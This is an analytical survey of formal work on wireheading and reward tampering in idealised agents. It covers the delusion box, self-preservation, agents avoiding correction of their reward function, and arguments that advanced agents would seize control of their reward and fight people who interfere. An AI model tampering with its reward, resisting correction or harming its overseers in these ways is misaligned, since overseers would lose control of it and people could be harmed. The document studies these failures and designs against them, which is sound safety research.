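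The machine could also do something other than wait or attack. Another participant thought leaving in a spaceship with its button would be simpler and less risky for AIXI, since nobody would seriously bother to pursue it. The machine might also find an attack too dangerous if many other AI systems were guarding the resources it wanted. In the calculation above, the guards would raise f for attacking, while leaving would have a lower f. By Bostrom's argument, the machine has a reason to use more resources if they make its reward even slightly safer, but that reason is weaker when taking them provokes people who would otherwise have left it alone.

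Limiting the reward removes a machine's motive to pursue ever-larger rewards, but not its motive to reduce the risk of losing the reward it has. Bostrom argues that an AI whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips would never be completely certain that it had succeeded, so it could always improve its chances a little by making more or checking again. Similarly, a machine with the maximum reward could keep looking for threats to that reward.

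A better argument that AIXI would go idle is that its mathematics treats the agent as separate from the world it acts on. The participant who listed the three options thought AIXI would have no concept of its own physical existence, so it would not realise that pulling out its power cord would end its rewards. He expected it to keep pressing the button until it ran out of electricity. A critic replied that any agent that cares about future reward will plan to protect it, whether or not we call it conscious. That is true only if the agent can predict what would stop the reward.

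AIXI could learn to predict some interruptions more easily than others. The LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* imagines people teaching AIXI to avoid a cliff by pressing a punishment button whenever it nears the edge. AIXI observes that their hands move towards the button just before each punishment, and infers that removing the hands might prevent the punishments. If it can test this, it will find that it is right. It could therefore learn to get rid of people who lower its reward without knowing anything about its own hardware. It can't learn about permanent shutdown from experience, because it receives no observations afterwards. It might therefore fight over the button and still fail to protect its power supply. Even the participant who expected AIXI to let its electricity run out thought it could do "quite a lot of damage" before it settled down to press.

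## Formal results in which ideal agents seize their reward

In 2011 Ring and Orseau formalised the warning about reward maximisers. Yudkowsky had already argued informally, as LessWrong's *Delusion box* notes, that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau let four ideal agents with different goals rewrite their own observations, and worked out which ones would do so regularly. They concluded that a reward learner and two agents with no reward signal would, but that an agent whose only goal is to learn about its environment would not.

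### Four agents with one design

Each agent takes an action, receives an observation, and repeats. Its history, h, is the list of everything it has done and observed. Apart from its possible actions and observations, three things describe it completely:

- Its utility function, u(h), gives each history a value between 0 and 1.
- Its horizon function, w(t, k), sets how much utility at step k counts when the agent is choosing at step t.
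- Its prior, ρ, gives a probability to every program that could be producing its observations. AIXI is a reward learner whose prior favours short programs.

The agent takes the action with the highest value, which it calculates from two equations:

v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao), summed over every observation o

v(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + the highest v(ha) over every action a

The history h followed by action a is written ha, hao is ha followed by observation o, and |h| is the number of steps so far. The value of an action is the average value of the histories it could lead to, weighted by their probability. The value of a history is its own weighted utility plus the value of the best action available next. Because each equation uses the other, the agent looks ahead through every possible sequence of actions and observations.

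The four agents differ only in their utility and horizon functions.

| Agent | Utility at each step | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learner | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | The next m steps, all equally |
| Goal-seeker | 1 when its observations meet the goal, which can happen only once, and otherwise 0 | Every step, each half as much as the one before |
| Predictor | 1 if it predicted the latest observation correctly, and otherwise 0 | The next m steps, all equally |
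| Knowledge-seeker | −ρ(h), which is higher the less probable the history was | Only the step m steps ahead |

The knowledge-seeker's utility is negative, so it doesn't strictly fit the range from 0 to 1. Adding 1 to it would fix this without changing any of the agent's decisions.

### A box between the world and the senses

The delusion box is a function, d, that transforms each observation from the world before the agent receives it. At each step, the agent outputs an ordinary action and a program for the box to run. The box's initial program leaves every observation unchanged.

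In the greenhouse, the controller could program the box to replace every reward the register sends with the maximum, so that it would receive the maximum every night, whatever the temperature. The box stands for any mechanism that gives an agent this kind of control over its inputs. One of Ring and Orseau's examples is an agent that reprograms the hardware that issues its reward. They write that, from the agent's point of view, "it is just doing its job".

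Two of Ring and Orseau's assumptions make the box easier to use than a real device would be. First, nothing in the outside world can read the program in the box, so nobody can react to it. Second, the agent has explored enough to learn that its actions include a program for a box, which it doesn't know at the start. They write P(DB) for the probability the agent assigns to the box's existence, and assume this is as high as each argument needs.

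### How sure the reward learner must be

Suppose the reward learner expects an average reward of r̄ per step if there is a box and the learner does not use it. We can find out when the learner will certainly use the box by making the assumptions least favorable to using it.

If the agent tries to use the box, it gets a reward of 1 at every step if there is a box and at least 0 if there isn't, so trying to use the box is worth at least P(DB). If the agent ignores the box, it gets r̄ if there is one and at most 1 if there isn't, so ignoring the box is worth at most P(DB) · r̄ + 1 − P(DB).

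The agent must prefer the box once the lowest value of using it is greater than the highest value of ignoring it:

P(DB) > P(DB) · r̄ + 1 − P(DB)

P(DB) · (2 − r̄) > 1

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄)

If r̄ is 0.5, the agent uses the box by the time it is 66.7 per cent sure that the box exists, and this figure rises to 90.9 per cent if r̄ is 0.9. An agent that already does well at its task has less to gain from using the box, so it may need to be surer.

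It may also start much earlier, because the calculation uses the lowest possible value for trying the box and the highest possible value for ignoring it. Suppose a greenhouse controller gets a reward of 0.8 a night for heating the air, and can keep heating while it sends a program to the box. If it sends the program, it gets 1 if the box exists and still gets 0.8 if it doesn't. Even if the chance that the box exists is only one in a thousand, sending the program is worth 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.8 = 0.8002, slightly more than the 0.8 for not sending it.

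Ring and Orseau point out in a footnote that the safeguards of a Gödel machine would not stop the agent either. A constant reward of 1 is the best possible result under the reward learner's current utility function, so the proof that the machine requires may well exist.

The assumption that the agent has found the box is harder to justify. Hibbard restates the argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) and says that the agent can bring P(DB) arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring. But an ideal reward learner explores only when it expects exploration to increase its reward. Orseau and Ring acknowledge in a 2012 follow-up, *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, that such an agent stops exploring after a while in some environments.

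For example, suppose a controller earns 0.9 a night and looks 1,000 nights ahead. This time, it loses one night's reward if it tests for the box and there is no box. Carrying on as usual earns 900. Testing earns 1,000 if the box exists and 899.1 if it doesn't, so the controller runs the test only if P(DB) is above about 0.9 per cent. If its estimate starts below that and nothing else raises it, the controller never finds out whether the box exists. A controller that looked a million nights ahead would run the test if P(DB) were above about one in 111,000.

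The first of these controllers behaves well because it lacks experience, like Turner's system that never reaches its reward button. But unlike Turner's system, which has never considered the button, this controller has considered the box and decided that the test isn't worthwhile.

### A goal that false readings can satisfy

The goal-seeker has no reward signal to seize, but its goal is a function of its observations. Suppose a greenhouse controller's goal is to observe three warm readings in a row. It would need ten actions to get those readings by heating the air, but it can use the box to give itself the same readings immediately.

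Each step of delay halves the value of the goal, so success after three steps is worth 2^−3, or 1/8, and success after ten is worth 2^−10, or 1/1,024. The agent will use the box by the time P(DB)/8 exceeds 1/1,024, which happens when P(DB) exceeds 2^−7, or about 0.008. In general, if the shortest observations that satisfy the goal take n steps and the honest route takes l actions, the threshold for P(DB) is 2^(n − l).

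The threshold is very low because the agent discounts delay steeply. If each step of delay reduced the value of the goal by only 1 per cent, the threshold would be 0.99^7, or about 93 per cent. The threshold also depends on how many actions it takes to heat the air. With the original discounting, it would be 50 per cent if heating the air took four actions instead of ten, and if it took three, the box would save no time.

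### An agent that wants to be right

The predictor's goal is to make correct predictions, and it can guarantee them by choosing what it will see. Ring and Orseau argue that it will discover the box well before it understands the rest of its environment.

Suppose there are only two possible observations at each step, and the agent always predicts the one it considers more probable. Each wrong prediction then rules out environments that held at least half of the agent's remaining probability. An agent that initially gave its true environment a probability of 2^−100 could therefore make up to about 100 errors before it had learned everything. But many different environments contain a delusion box. If their combined initial probability was 1/32, or 2^−5, about five errors could be enough to convince the agent that it was in one of them.

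At that point it can program the box to show the same observation forever, and it will never make another prediction error. If it looked at the real world instead, it could make up to about 95 more. Avoiding those errors is a small gain for an agent that looks a million steps ahead, since it would get nearly all its predictions right anyway, but a small gain is enough because the agent loses nothing by using the box.

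The predictor and the goal-seeker use the box to replace what they see with observations of their own, which blinds them to the world. The reward learner can change one number in each observation and leave the rest alone. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to drug use, but note that, unlike a human user, it keeps its ability to reason and receive information about the world. It is therefore the most capable of the three after seizing its reward, and probably the most dangerous to anyone who tries to take the box away.

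### The agent that prefers the real world

The knowledge-seeker is nearly the opposite of the predictor. It learns most from surprising observations, because they rule out many of the environments it had thought possible. Its utility rises as the total probability of the environments still consistent with its history falls.

The agent wrote the program in the box, so every environment that contains a box predicts the same output, and seeing that output rules out none of those environments. In the example with the predictor, the total probability of the environments not yet ruled out would stay at 1/32 or above for as long as the agent watched the box. By observing the real world, the agent could eventually reduce it to 2^−100.

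Orseau gave a simpler explanation in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). He said that rewards are easy to fake, but that an agent cannot add new knowledge to its environment because it already knows what it would be adding. He also said that seeking knowledge might be the only non-trivial utility function that an agent can't fake, though he was not completely sure.

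The formal claim is more limited than this explanation suggests. Ring and Orseau argue that an optimal knowledge-seeker, which already knows its true environment, "will not consistently use" the box. They expect that an agent still learning about its environment will behave similarly. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the conditions that the box cannot produce random observations and that the environment is still unpredictable to the agent. A box that could produce real randomness would surprise the agent at every step.

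Randomness in the world outside the box causes a similar problem. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent worked only in deterministic environments, where the same actions always lead to the same observations. In other environments, it might mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". He accepted that one could call this self-delusion. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) had proved that the agent explores its world optimally in the long run for some horizon functions, but only for deterministic environments. At the time of the interview, he was finishing a paper with Hutter and Tor Lattimore on a version that could handle noise.

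Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent would be poorly suited to running a greenhouse, however, because it would keep the air warm only if it learned something by doing so, and it might learn more by letting the tomatoes freeze. Hibbard warns that knowledge-seekers could also do unintended harm in pursuit of their goal. For instance, a machine that wanted to run larger experiments would have a reason to take whatever equipment it needed, even though it would not wirehead.

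### A reward learner that guards its own code

The four agents were at first immortal and risked nothing by using the box. Ring and Orseau then made them vulnerable by putting their code inside the environment.

Orseau and Ring began this work in a companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011). In it, the same four kinds of agent can change their own code, which the environment can read but not alter. The paper introduces a test called the Simpleton Gambit. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains it, an agent can get an extremely high reward by taking an action that also leaves it unable to choose anything ever again. A utility maximiser accepts if the offer is genuine. If it has misjudged the offer, it gets very little and can do nothing about it. An agent that can change its own code can in effect die, because the code may stop pursuing the agent's utility.

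In the version with the delusion box, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. At each step the agent chooses a program for the box, an ordinary action, and a proposal for its own next code. The environment then returns an observation and the code that will actually run. Ring and Orseau also define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step where its code matches its initial code and 0 otherwise. They argue that, under certain conditions, an optimal reward learner with a delusion box behaves exactly like an optimal survival agent.

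To see how the box brings this about, suppose a reward learner looks 100 steps ahead and has to choose between two jobs. The safe one gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The other gives 0.9 per step but carries a 20 per cent chance that something wipes the agent's code at the start, after which it gets no reward.

| | Safe job | Risky job |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learner without a box | 100 × 0.5 = 50 | 0.8 × 100 × 0.9 = 72 |
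| Reward learner with a box | 100 × 1 = 100 | 0.8 × 100 × 1 = 80 |
| Survival agent | 100 × 1 = 100 | 0.8 × 100 × 1 = 80 |

The reward learner takes the risky job when it has no box, because that job gives more reward. With a box, it gets a reward of 1 at every step in either job, so only the danger to its code affects its choice.

As long as its code is intact, the reward learner sets the box to give a reward of 1. If something changes the code, the reward falls to 0. The reward learner's utility is therefore 1 exactly when the survival agent's is. The two agents also have the same horizon, so the same actions are best for both.

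This depends on two special conditions. The agent's code can only be the original or one replacement, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to give a reward of 0. The agent must also be able to see its true reward, along with everything else about the world, while the box gives it a false one. Otherwise it might miss information it needs to protect itself.

Ring and Orseau think the special case has wider significance, and that real reward learners could behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". But the restriction to one bad replacement matters, because a reward learner protects its code only when it needs the code to keep getting reward. Suppose the code could also become a very simple program that only kept the box set to 1. If that program were in no danger, the reward learner would be equally willing to become it, since it would still get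 100 over the next 100 steps. The survival agent would refuse, since it would get 0.

Still, the result answers Hutter's objection that a robot that hacked its reward would probably die. Here the agent seizes its reward and also protects itself, because once the box supplies the reward, the agent has only staying intact left to work on. This supports Bostrom's expectation that a machine would guard its reward after seizing it, but it doesn't show that the machine would attack anyone, since a survival agent might find hiding safer.

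The goal of surviving can also make an agent timid. Ring and Orseau describe an environment with two actions. One is safe, and the other deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. Once the survival agent thinks this environment is likely enough, it never tries the dangerous action again. If that action later became harmless, or even useful, the agent would not find out.

They are less definite about the other agents. The goal-seeker might look for somewhere safe and then use the box, or pursue its goal in the real world if that were safe enough. It could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The predictor has a harder choice, because it has to look at the world to avoid danger, and every look may lead to a wrong prediction. The knowledge-seeker also needs to protect its code, because it can't learn if the code is lost, but it doesn't become a survival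 agent, since staying intact is necessary for its goal but doesn't achieve it.

An agent's memory can be vulnerable too. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, the environment can rewrite what the agent remembers. Suppose the agent has two actions and, from the third step on, the environment rewards only the action the agent did not take at the second step. After every failure, the environment restores the agent's memory to its earlier state. An agent that always makes the same choice from the same memory repeats its mistake forever and gets no reward, while one that tosses a coin gets a reward about half the time. An ideal reward learner could therefore protect its code perfectly and still lose its reward. The 2011 argument about survival assumes that the agent's memory is reliable.

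### What the idealisation leaves out

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs, although they give proofs where they can. Hibbard agrees that the arguments for using the box look formal but are not complete proofs. The step from P(DB) to the reward learner's choice is simple algebra and hard to dispute. The weaker steps are the assumption that the agent has learned about the box and the expectation that agents still learning will eventually behave like optimal ones.

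The agents are also uncomputable, since in general they need unlimited time and memory. Ring and Orseau chose them because only an uncomputable agent can be guaranteed to find the best strategy. A real machine might overlook the box or misjudge what it does. But the incentive to use the box doesn't depend on unlimited computing power. Hibbard notes that the arguments work for any prior, not just AIXI's, and even if the agent models the world with a single randomised program. Any planner that maximises predicted reward and has the box in its model would make much the same comparison.

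A real planner would also have to give up reward while it built its box. Suppose a controller that earns 0.9 a night and looks 1,000 nights ahead could build a device that fakes a reward of 1 a night, but would earn nothing while building it. The device would be worth building only if it took fewer than 100 nights. If the controller earned 0.5 a night, the limit would be 500 nights. A high reward for the intended task therefore gives some protection, but less as the agent gets better at building things.

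The analysis is much less informative about what training would produce, because each agent's utility function is part of its definition. The work on self-modification doesn't describe training either. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) place self-modification in a general framework in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, and point out that standard learning algorithms such as Q-learning do not modify themselves in this sense. Experience changes how these algorithms behave but not the rule by which they learn. Cohen and colleagues later came closer to the question of what training would produce by studying an agent that has to work out its goal from the rewards it receives, but that agent is idealised too.

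The most important omission is an agent whose utility depends on the state of the world. Ring and Orseau write that all their agents except the knowledge-seeker are "not inherently interested in the environment, but only in some inner value". By design, the reward learner values a number it receives, the predictor values being right about its inputs, and the goal-seeker values certain observations. Despite its name, the goal-seeker is like the greenhouse controller that values the thermometer reading, not the one that values warm air. These three agents therefore don't show that every agent with a goal will use a delusion box. Dewey in 2011 and Hibbard in 2012 proposed agents with other kinds of utility function.

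## Formal results in which agents leave their reward alone

Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) appeared in the same conference volume as Ring and Orseau's paper on the delusion box. Dewey wrote that people can use reinforcement learning in the real world only to define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. Since people have other goals, he expected such general AI systems to often work at cross-purposes to us. His claim is almost as broad as the one Bostrom made three years later, but Dewey made it to explain why designers should build something else. Over the next decade he, Hibbard, Everitt and Hutter all defined ideal agents with no incentive to wirehead.

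### Utility functions over whole histories

A reward learner cares only about the reward numbers in its history. Dewey began with an agent whose utility function, U, covers everything in the history, including the agent's own actions. The agent takes the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(h | a) · U(h), summed over every possible history h,

where P(h | a) is the probability that h happens if the agent takes that action.

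Suppose the greenhouse controller predicts that it will overwrite the register and then read 100. A reward learner values that history at 100. Dewey's agent can value it at 2, because the history also records the overwriting, and its designers can write U so that readings after such an act add no utility. Like Omohundro's chess machine, Dewey's agent would gain nothing by replacing U, even with a function that always returns 100. If it saw signs that someone had tampered with the thermometer, it would treat a warm reading as weaker evidence of warm air and expect less utility.

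Dewey noted that any agent can be described as maximising some utility function over histories. For a reward learner, that function is the sum of the rewards, and an agent maximising it still overwrites the register that holds its reward. The protection comes from a utility function that distinguishes histories with tampering from those without, which the designers would have to write in advance for histories they had never imagined.

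Dewey's solution was the value learner, which starts with many possible utility functions and learns from experience which one is right. It maximises

Σ P(h | a) · Σ P(U | h) · U(h),

where the inner sum covers every candidate U, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one given everything in h.

An online essay, *Value learners & wireheading*, describes a drone that can deliver your sandwich to your workplace or your home. Suppose the drone thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that you want the sandwich at work, and that a correct delivery is worth 1. Flying to work is then worth 0.7 and flying home is worth 0.3. If the delay from phoning you first reduces the value of a correct delivery by 0.05, phoning is worth 0.95, so the drone phones.

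Now suppose the drone is already near your home and can play itself a recording of your voice saying "home". If it treats any such message as proof of what you want, playing the recording and flying home is worth 1. If it takes into account that it played the recording itself, it learns nothing from the message, and flying home is still worth 0.3. The result depends on the rule P(U | h), and Dewey says designers have to give the agent an idea of what counts as evidence.

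Tyler (2011) posted a link to a draft of Dewey's paper in an online discussion group. One participant, Curt Welch, agreed that reward maximisers would succumb to wireheading, but complained that Dewey had written a whole paper about reinforcement-learning machines without mentioning reinforcement learning. Welch considered value learners to be reinforcement learners too. The published abstract does use the term "reinforcement learning", but only for agents that maximise expected reward.

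### Hibbard's model of the world

Hibbard's agent first infers a model of the world from its actions and observations, and then calculates utility from the state of that model. He explains the idea using his dogs. They are out of sight, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and he believes they are resting because he can't hear them. He judges their happiness from his model of the house. When he watches a film on television, he uses the false observations it gives him to update his model of a make-believe world and leaves his model of the real world unchanged.

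The simpler of his two formal examples has a switch that is set to on or off at random every four steps and doesn't change in between. At each step the agent guesses the switch's position at the next step, and its utility is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It can normally see the switch, but it can also choose to see "on" or "off" regardless of the true position, which gives it a simple delusion box.

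An agent that watches the switch is certain of three guesses out of four and has an even chance on the other, so its average utility is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875.

An agent that always uses the box has to guess blindly and averages 0.5. If the agent's utility depended on whether its guess matched what it saw, it could use the box to show itself whatever it had guessed and would average 1.

The agent has to learn to distinguish the switch from its view of the switch. During training, it turns the box on for a step or two and then off again, and finds that its view returns to what it was before. Something outside its view must have stored the switch's position, so its model needs a separate variable for the switch. Its utility function then refers to that variable.

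Hibbard concludes that the agent will not delude itself, but his example supports only the slightly weaker claim that it has no reason to. Because the switch cannot move for four steps, the agent could take one accurate reading every four steps, watch the box's false readings the rest of the time, and still average 0.875. On those other steps, it has no reason to avoid the box either. In his other example, the world has a 1 per cent chance of departing from its usual pattern at every step, so the agent always has a reason to keep looking. Hibbard acknowledges that in a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would gain nothing more from observation.

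The drawback is what he calls an "unavoidable complexity" in the utility function. Designers have to define the function before the agent has learned its model, so they cannot refer to the model's variables and must instead write a description for the agent to match later. For example, the utility might be 1 when John Smith is healthy, and the agent would have to find John Smith and his health in the model it had learned. If nothing in the model matches the description, the agent fails or keeps searching.

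A description can also match the wrong thing. A greenhouse controller told to value "the warmth of the air" might have a model that uses one variable for both the air and the thermometer bulb. It would not distinguish heating the greenhouse from heating the bulb, and would choose whichever was easier.

Hibbard thinks the approach should work in the physical world, where designers know a lot about what the agent will find, but not in an environment they know nothing about. He demonstrates it with two examples but does not prove that it works for any broad class of agents.

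### Reward as evidence

Rewarding a machine for winning at chess is much easier than describing winning in terms of variables that the machine has not learned yet. Everitt and Hutter tried to keep this advantage without the incentive to wirehead. In their design, value reinforcement learning, the agent treats reward as evidence about a utility function it does not know.

The agent takes one action, which leads to a state s. A judge who knows the true utility function, u*, issues the reward u*(s). The agent receives d(u*(s)), where d represents whatever the agent has done to its sensor. If it has left the sensor alone, it receives the judge's reward unchanged, but if it has fixed the sensor at 1, it receives 1 whatever reward the judge issues.

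The agent has two sets of beliefs:

- B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will then receive reward r. Both take tampering into account.
- C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function. Adding up C(u) for every u that gives state s the value r yields C(r | s), the probability that s deserves r.

The value of an action is

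V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s), summed over every s, r and u,

where C(u | s, r) is the agent's belief about u after it has received r in state s.

With nothing added, this agent is equivalent to a reward learner. When it receives r in state s, it rules out every utility function that gives s a different value, so it always concludes that the state is worth r. Everitt and Hutter prove that V(a) then equals the expected reward.

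They illustrate the danger with a chess agent that can reach either a neutral position or a lost one. The agent has two candidate utility functions, and the first is the true one.

| Utility function | Probability | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, the only utility function that fits the evidence is "losing is good". The agent becomes certain that this function is the true one, so it values the loss at 1. The neutral position is worth 0, so the agent chooses to lose. It has manipulated the evidence to favour a goal that is easier to satisfy, much like the drone that plays itself a recording.

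Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting the agent to consistency-preserving actions, those for which B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. The agent must think that each reward is as likely to be received in a state as it is to be what the state deserves. In the lost position, the agent thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the state deserves a reward of 1. Tampering with the sensor would make a reward of 1 certain, so the restriction rules it out. Losing without tampering is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

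Their main theorem states that for every permitted action,

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s), summed over every s and u.

The received reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent cannot gain by changing it. The proof takes one step. For a permitted action, the agent can use C(r | s) in place of B(r | s), and the average of its later beliefs, Σ C(r | s) · C(u | s, r), equals its present belief, C(u). The agent can still learn from the reward it receives, but it cannot choose an action to push its beliefs in a particular direction.

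The restriction adapts a principle from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which is about agents that learn their values as they develop and may try to influence what they learn. Everitt and Hutter compare the restriction to looking in a fridge for milk. Seeing milk should be evidence that there is some, but deciding to look should not. Tampering is like deciding to look while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

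They also ran a small experiment with ten candidate utility functions and 20 states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four conditions of the sensor. The sensor could report the reward correctly, reverse its sign, or be stuck at −3 or 3, the lowest and highest possible rewards. The reward learner always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. The restricted agent worked out C(u) from two states the experimenters knew to be free of tampering, and under most settings it could choose only states where the sensor worked correctly. Both agents knew in advance what every action would do, so the experiment checks the algebra and is not evidence about trained systems.

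The designers need a C(u) that agrees with B whenever the sensor is working, but they do not have to list which actions count as tampering. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to find such a C(u) outside small examples, and they leave longer sequences of actions to later work. Harmless tampering may still be possible, since an agent that fixed its sensor at 0 in the neutral position would receive exactly the reward it expected to deserve.

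A more serious problem can arise if one of the candidate utility functions values each state at whatever reward the agent receives there. This function fits every reward, whether or not the agent has tampered with it. If the agent gives the function enough weight, the incentive to wirehead returns. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such functions might start with too little probability to matter.

### Changing the goal

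In a companion paper, Everitt and colleagues asked when an agent would rewrite its own utility function. They imagine an agent that plays chess by typing its moves and discovers a bug that lets it type a command instead. The command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. They compare three ways in which the agent might evaluate this:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
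- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but does not foresee that a new one would change how it plays.
- A realistic agent judges the future by its present utility function and foresees the change in its play.

Suppose good play is worth 0.6 a step and aimless play 0.1, and each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Playing well forever is then worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. If the agent types the command alongside one last good move and plays aimlessly afterwards, the future is worth, by its present utility function, 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.5.

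| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command, and the ignorant agent is indifferent and might type it by accident. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent makes only changes that leave its future actions optimal by its original utility function. This formalizes Omohundro's argument about the chess machine. Hibbard had already proved that an agent would keep its utility function if it changed itself only for a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not need that condition, so it holds even if the agent breaks ties at random.

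A realistic agent can still wirehead. Everitt and colleagues note in a footnote that their theorem does not rule out the agent altering the chessboard program to get a high reward without winning.

### Tampering with the reward function or with its inputs

Everitt and colleagues treated these two problems separately in their work on reward tampering, first posted in 2019. An agent can tamper with the reward function, the program that calculates its reward, or with the information that program receives. The greenhouse controller tampers with the reward function if it changes the program that writes to its register, and with the information if it warms the thermometer.

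They analyse both with causal diagrams, in which arrows show what can influence what. An agent has a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to the reward it is maximising. A diagram can therefore show that a design lacks this incentive, but it cannot show that the incentive exists, because an agent may lack it even when there is such a chain.

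The running example is an agent on a grid that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent passes a user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on squares that change what the function rewards. The agent's behaviour depends on how it uses the reward function.

| How the agent plans | What it does |
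|---|---|
| It maximises whatever reward it will receive | Makes the function pay for both and collects both |
| It uses the present function and takes account of later changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| It uses the present function and ignores later changes to it | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
| It tries to learn what the user intends | Goes to the user at once and then collects diamonds |

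An ordinary reward learner maximises Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state at step t and Θ_t is the reward function in force at that step. The two agents that use the present function instead maximise Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), where k is the present step. They gain nothing by making a later function give more reward, because they never use it to score their plans. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines. An agent that takes account of later changes still wants its future self to pursue the same reward, so it avoids the user.

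These results depend on easily overlooked assumptions. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the reward function, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

Protecting the reward function does not protect its inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera, and the unaltered reward function rewards it for them. One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues take from Hibbard, is to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. The reward function then has to interpret those beliefs correctly. One predictive model might represent 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function were not updated to match,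 it would start to reward the opposite behaviour.

Designers can in principle combine remedies to remove the agent's incentive for both kinds of tampering, however capable it becomes. Everitt and colleagues do not expect locks or encryption to hold indefinitely against a sufficiently capable agent.

Everitt and colleagues also connect the theory to existing algorithms. Earlier analyses suggest that some versions of SARSA may naturally take account of later changes to the reward function, while Q-learning may ignore them. Both are standard learning algorithms, so two systems trained on identical rewards might respond differently to a correction. Everitt and colleagues consider only the objective that designers set, and don't address whether training might produce a system with an objective of its own.

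### The argument that advanced agents would intervene

Hutter helped design the agent that treats reward as evidence. Six years later, Cohen and colleagues, including Hutter, argued that advanced agents learning their goal from reward would seize control of the reward, because they could never rule out that the reward itself was the goal.

In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the problem with a hypothetical magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect its reward, and two hypotheses fit all its experience. Its reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera reads. The agent can test them by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If this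 raises its reward, the agent has a reason to keep the card there and to stop anyone who might remove it.

Cohen and colleagues reach their conclusion from six assumptions, which in outline are:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about how its environment works.
- It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on the result.
- It does not start with a strong bias towards the hypothesis that its reward depends on the distant thing people care about.
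- Testing the two hypotheses costs little, whichever is true.
- If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
- An advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent at any game it is possible to win.

The paper differs most from Everitt and Hutter in its assumption about bias. They hoped that a utility function equal to the received reward would start with very little probability. A small bias toward the box would not stop the agent from testing the camera hypothesis, for the same reason that a patient controller tests for a delusion box it thinks unlikely to exist. If the box shows 0.6, the agent plans 1,000 steps ahead, and a failed test loses it one step's reward, it runs the test whenever it thinks the camera hypothesis is more than about 0.15 per cent likely. An agent that began a thousand times more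 confident in the box hypothesis than in the camera hypothesis would not run the test, but it would if it planned 10,000 steps ahead.

The last two assumptions concern power. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that the assumption of a rich choice of actions fails for an AI that can perform only restricted actions, though internet access could give it many more.

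Cohen and colleagues discuss several designs that might escape the argument and raise concerns about each. A myopic agent would care only about reward in the near future, and a risk-averse one would avoid actions whose results it could not predict. An agent could also imitate people, or infer what they want from their behaviour. A quantiliser would choose at random among the better actions that a person might take instead of searching for the best one.

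Other replies dispute that a trained system would try to explain its reward at all. Turner's argument that training reinforces whatever computations led to reward implies that such a system may never compare the box with the camera. The host of Hear This Idea raised this objection with Cohen and described the paper as one specific story about how advanced AI might go wrong. Some alignment researchers have also objected that arguments of this kind, including Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, rely mostly on abstract concepts. The paper's six assumptions do not address Turner's objection, because they describe how well the agent reasons and what it can do, and the agent is already defined as aiming to maximise reward.

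None of the formal results shows which kind of agent people will build. Dewey came closest in 2011, when he wrote that reinforcement learning can define only reward maximisers, but his theory of value learners neither depends on that claim nor proves it. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen asks whether researchers can design advanced agents that avoid his paper's assumptions, and whether laws could stop people from deploying agents that satisfy them.

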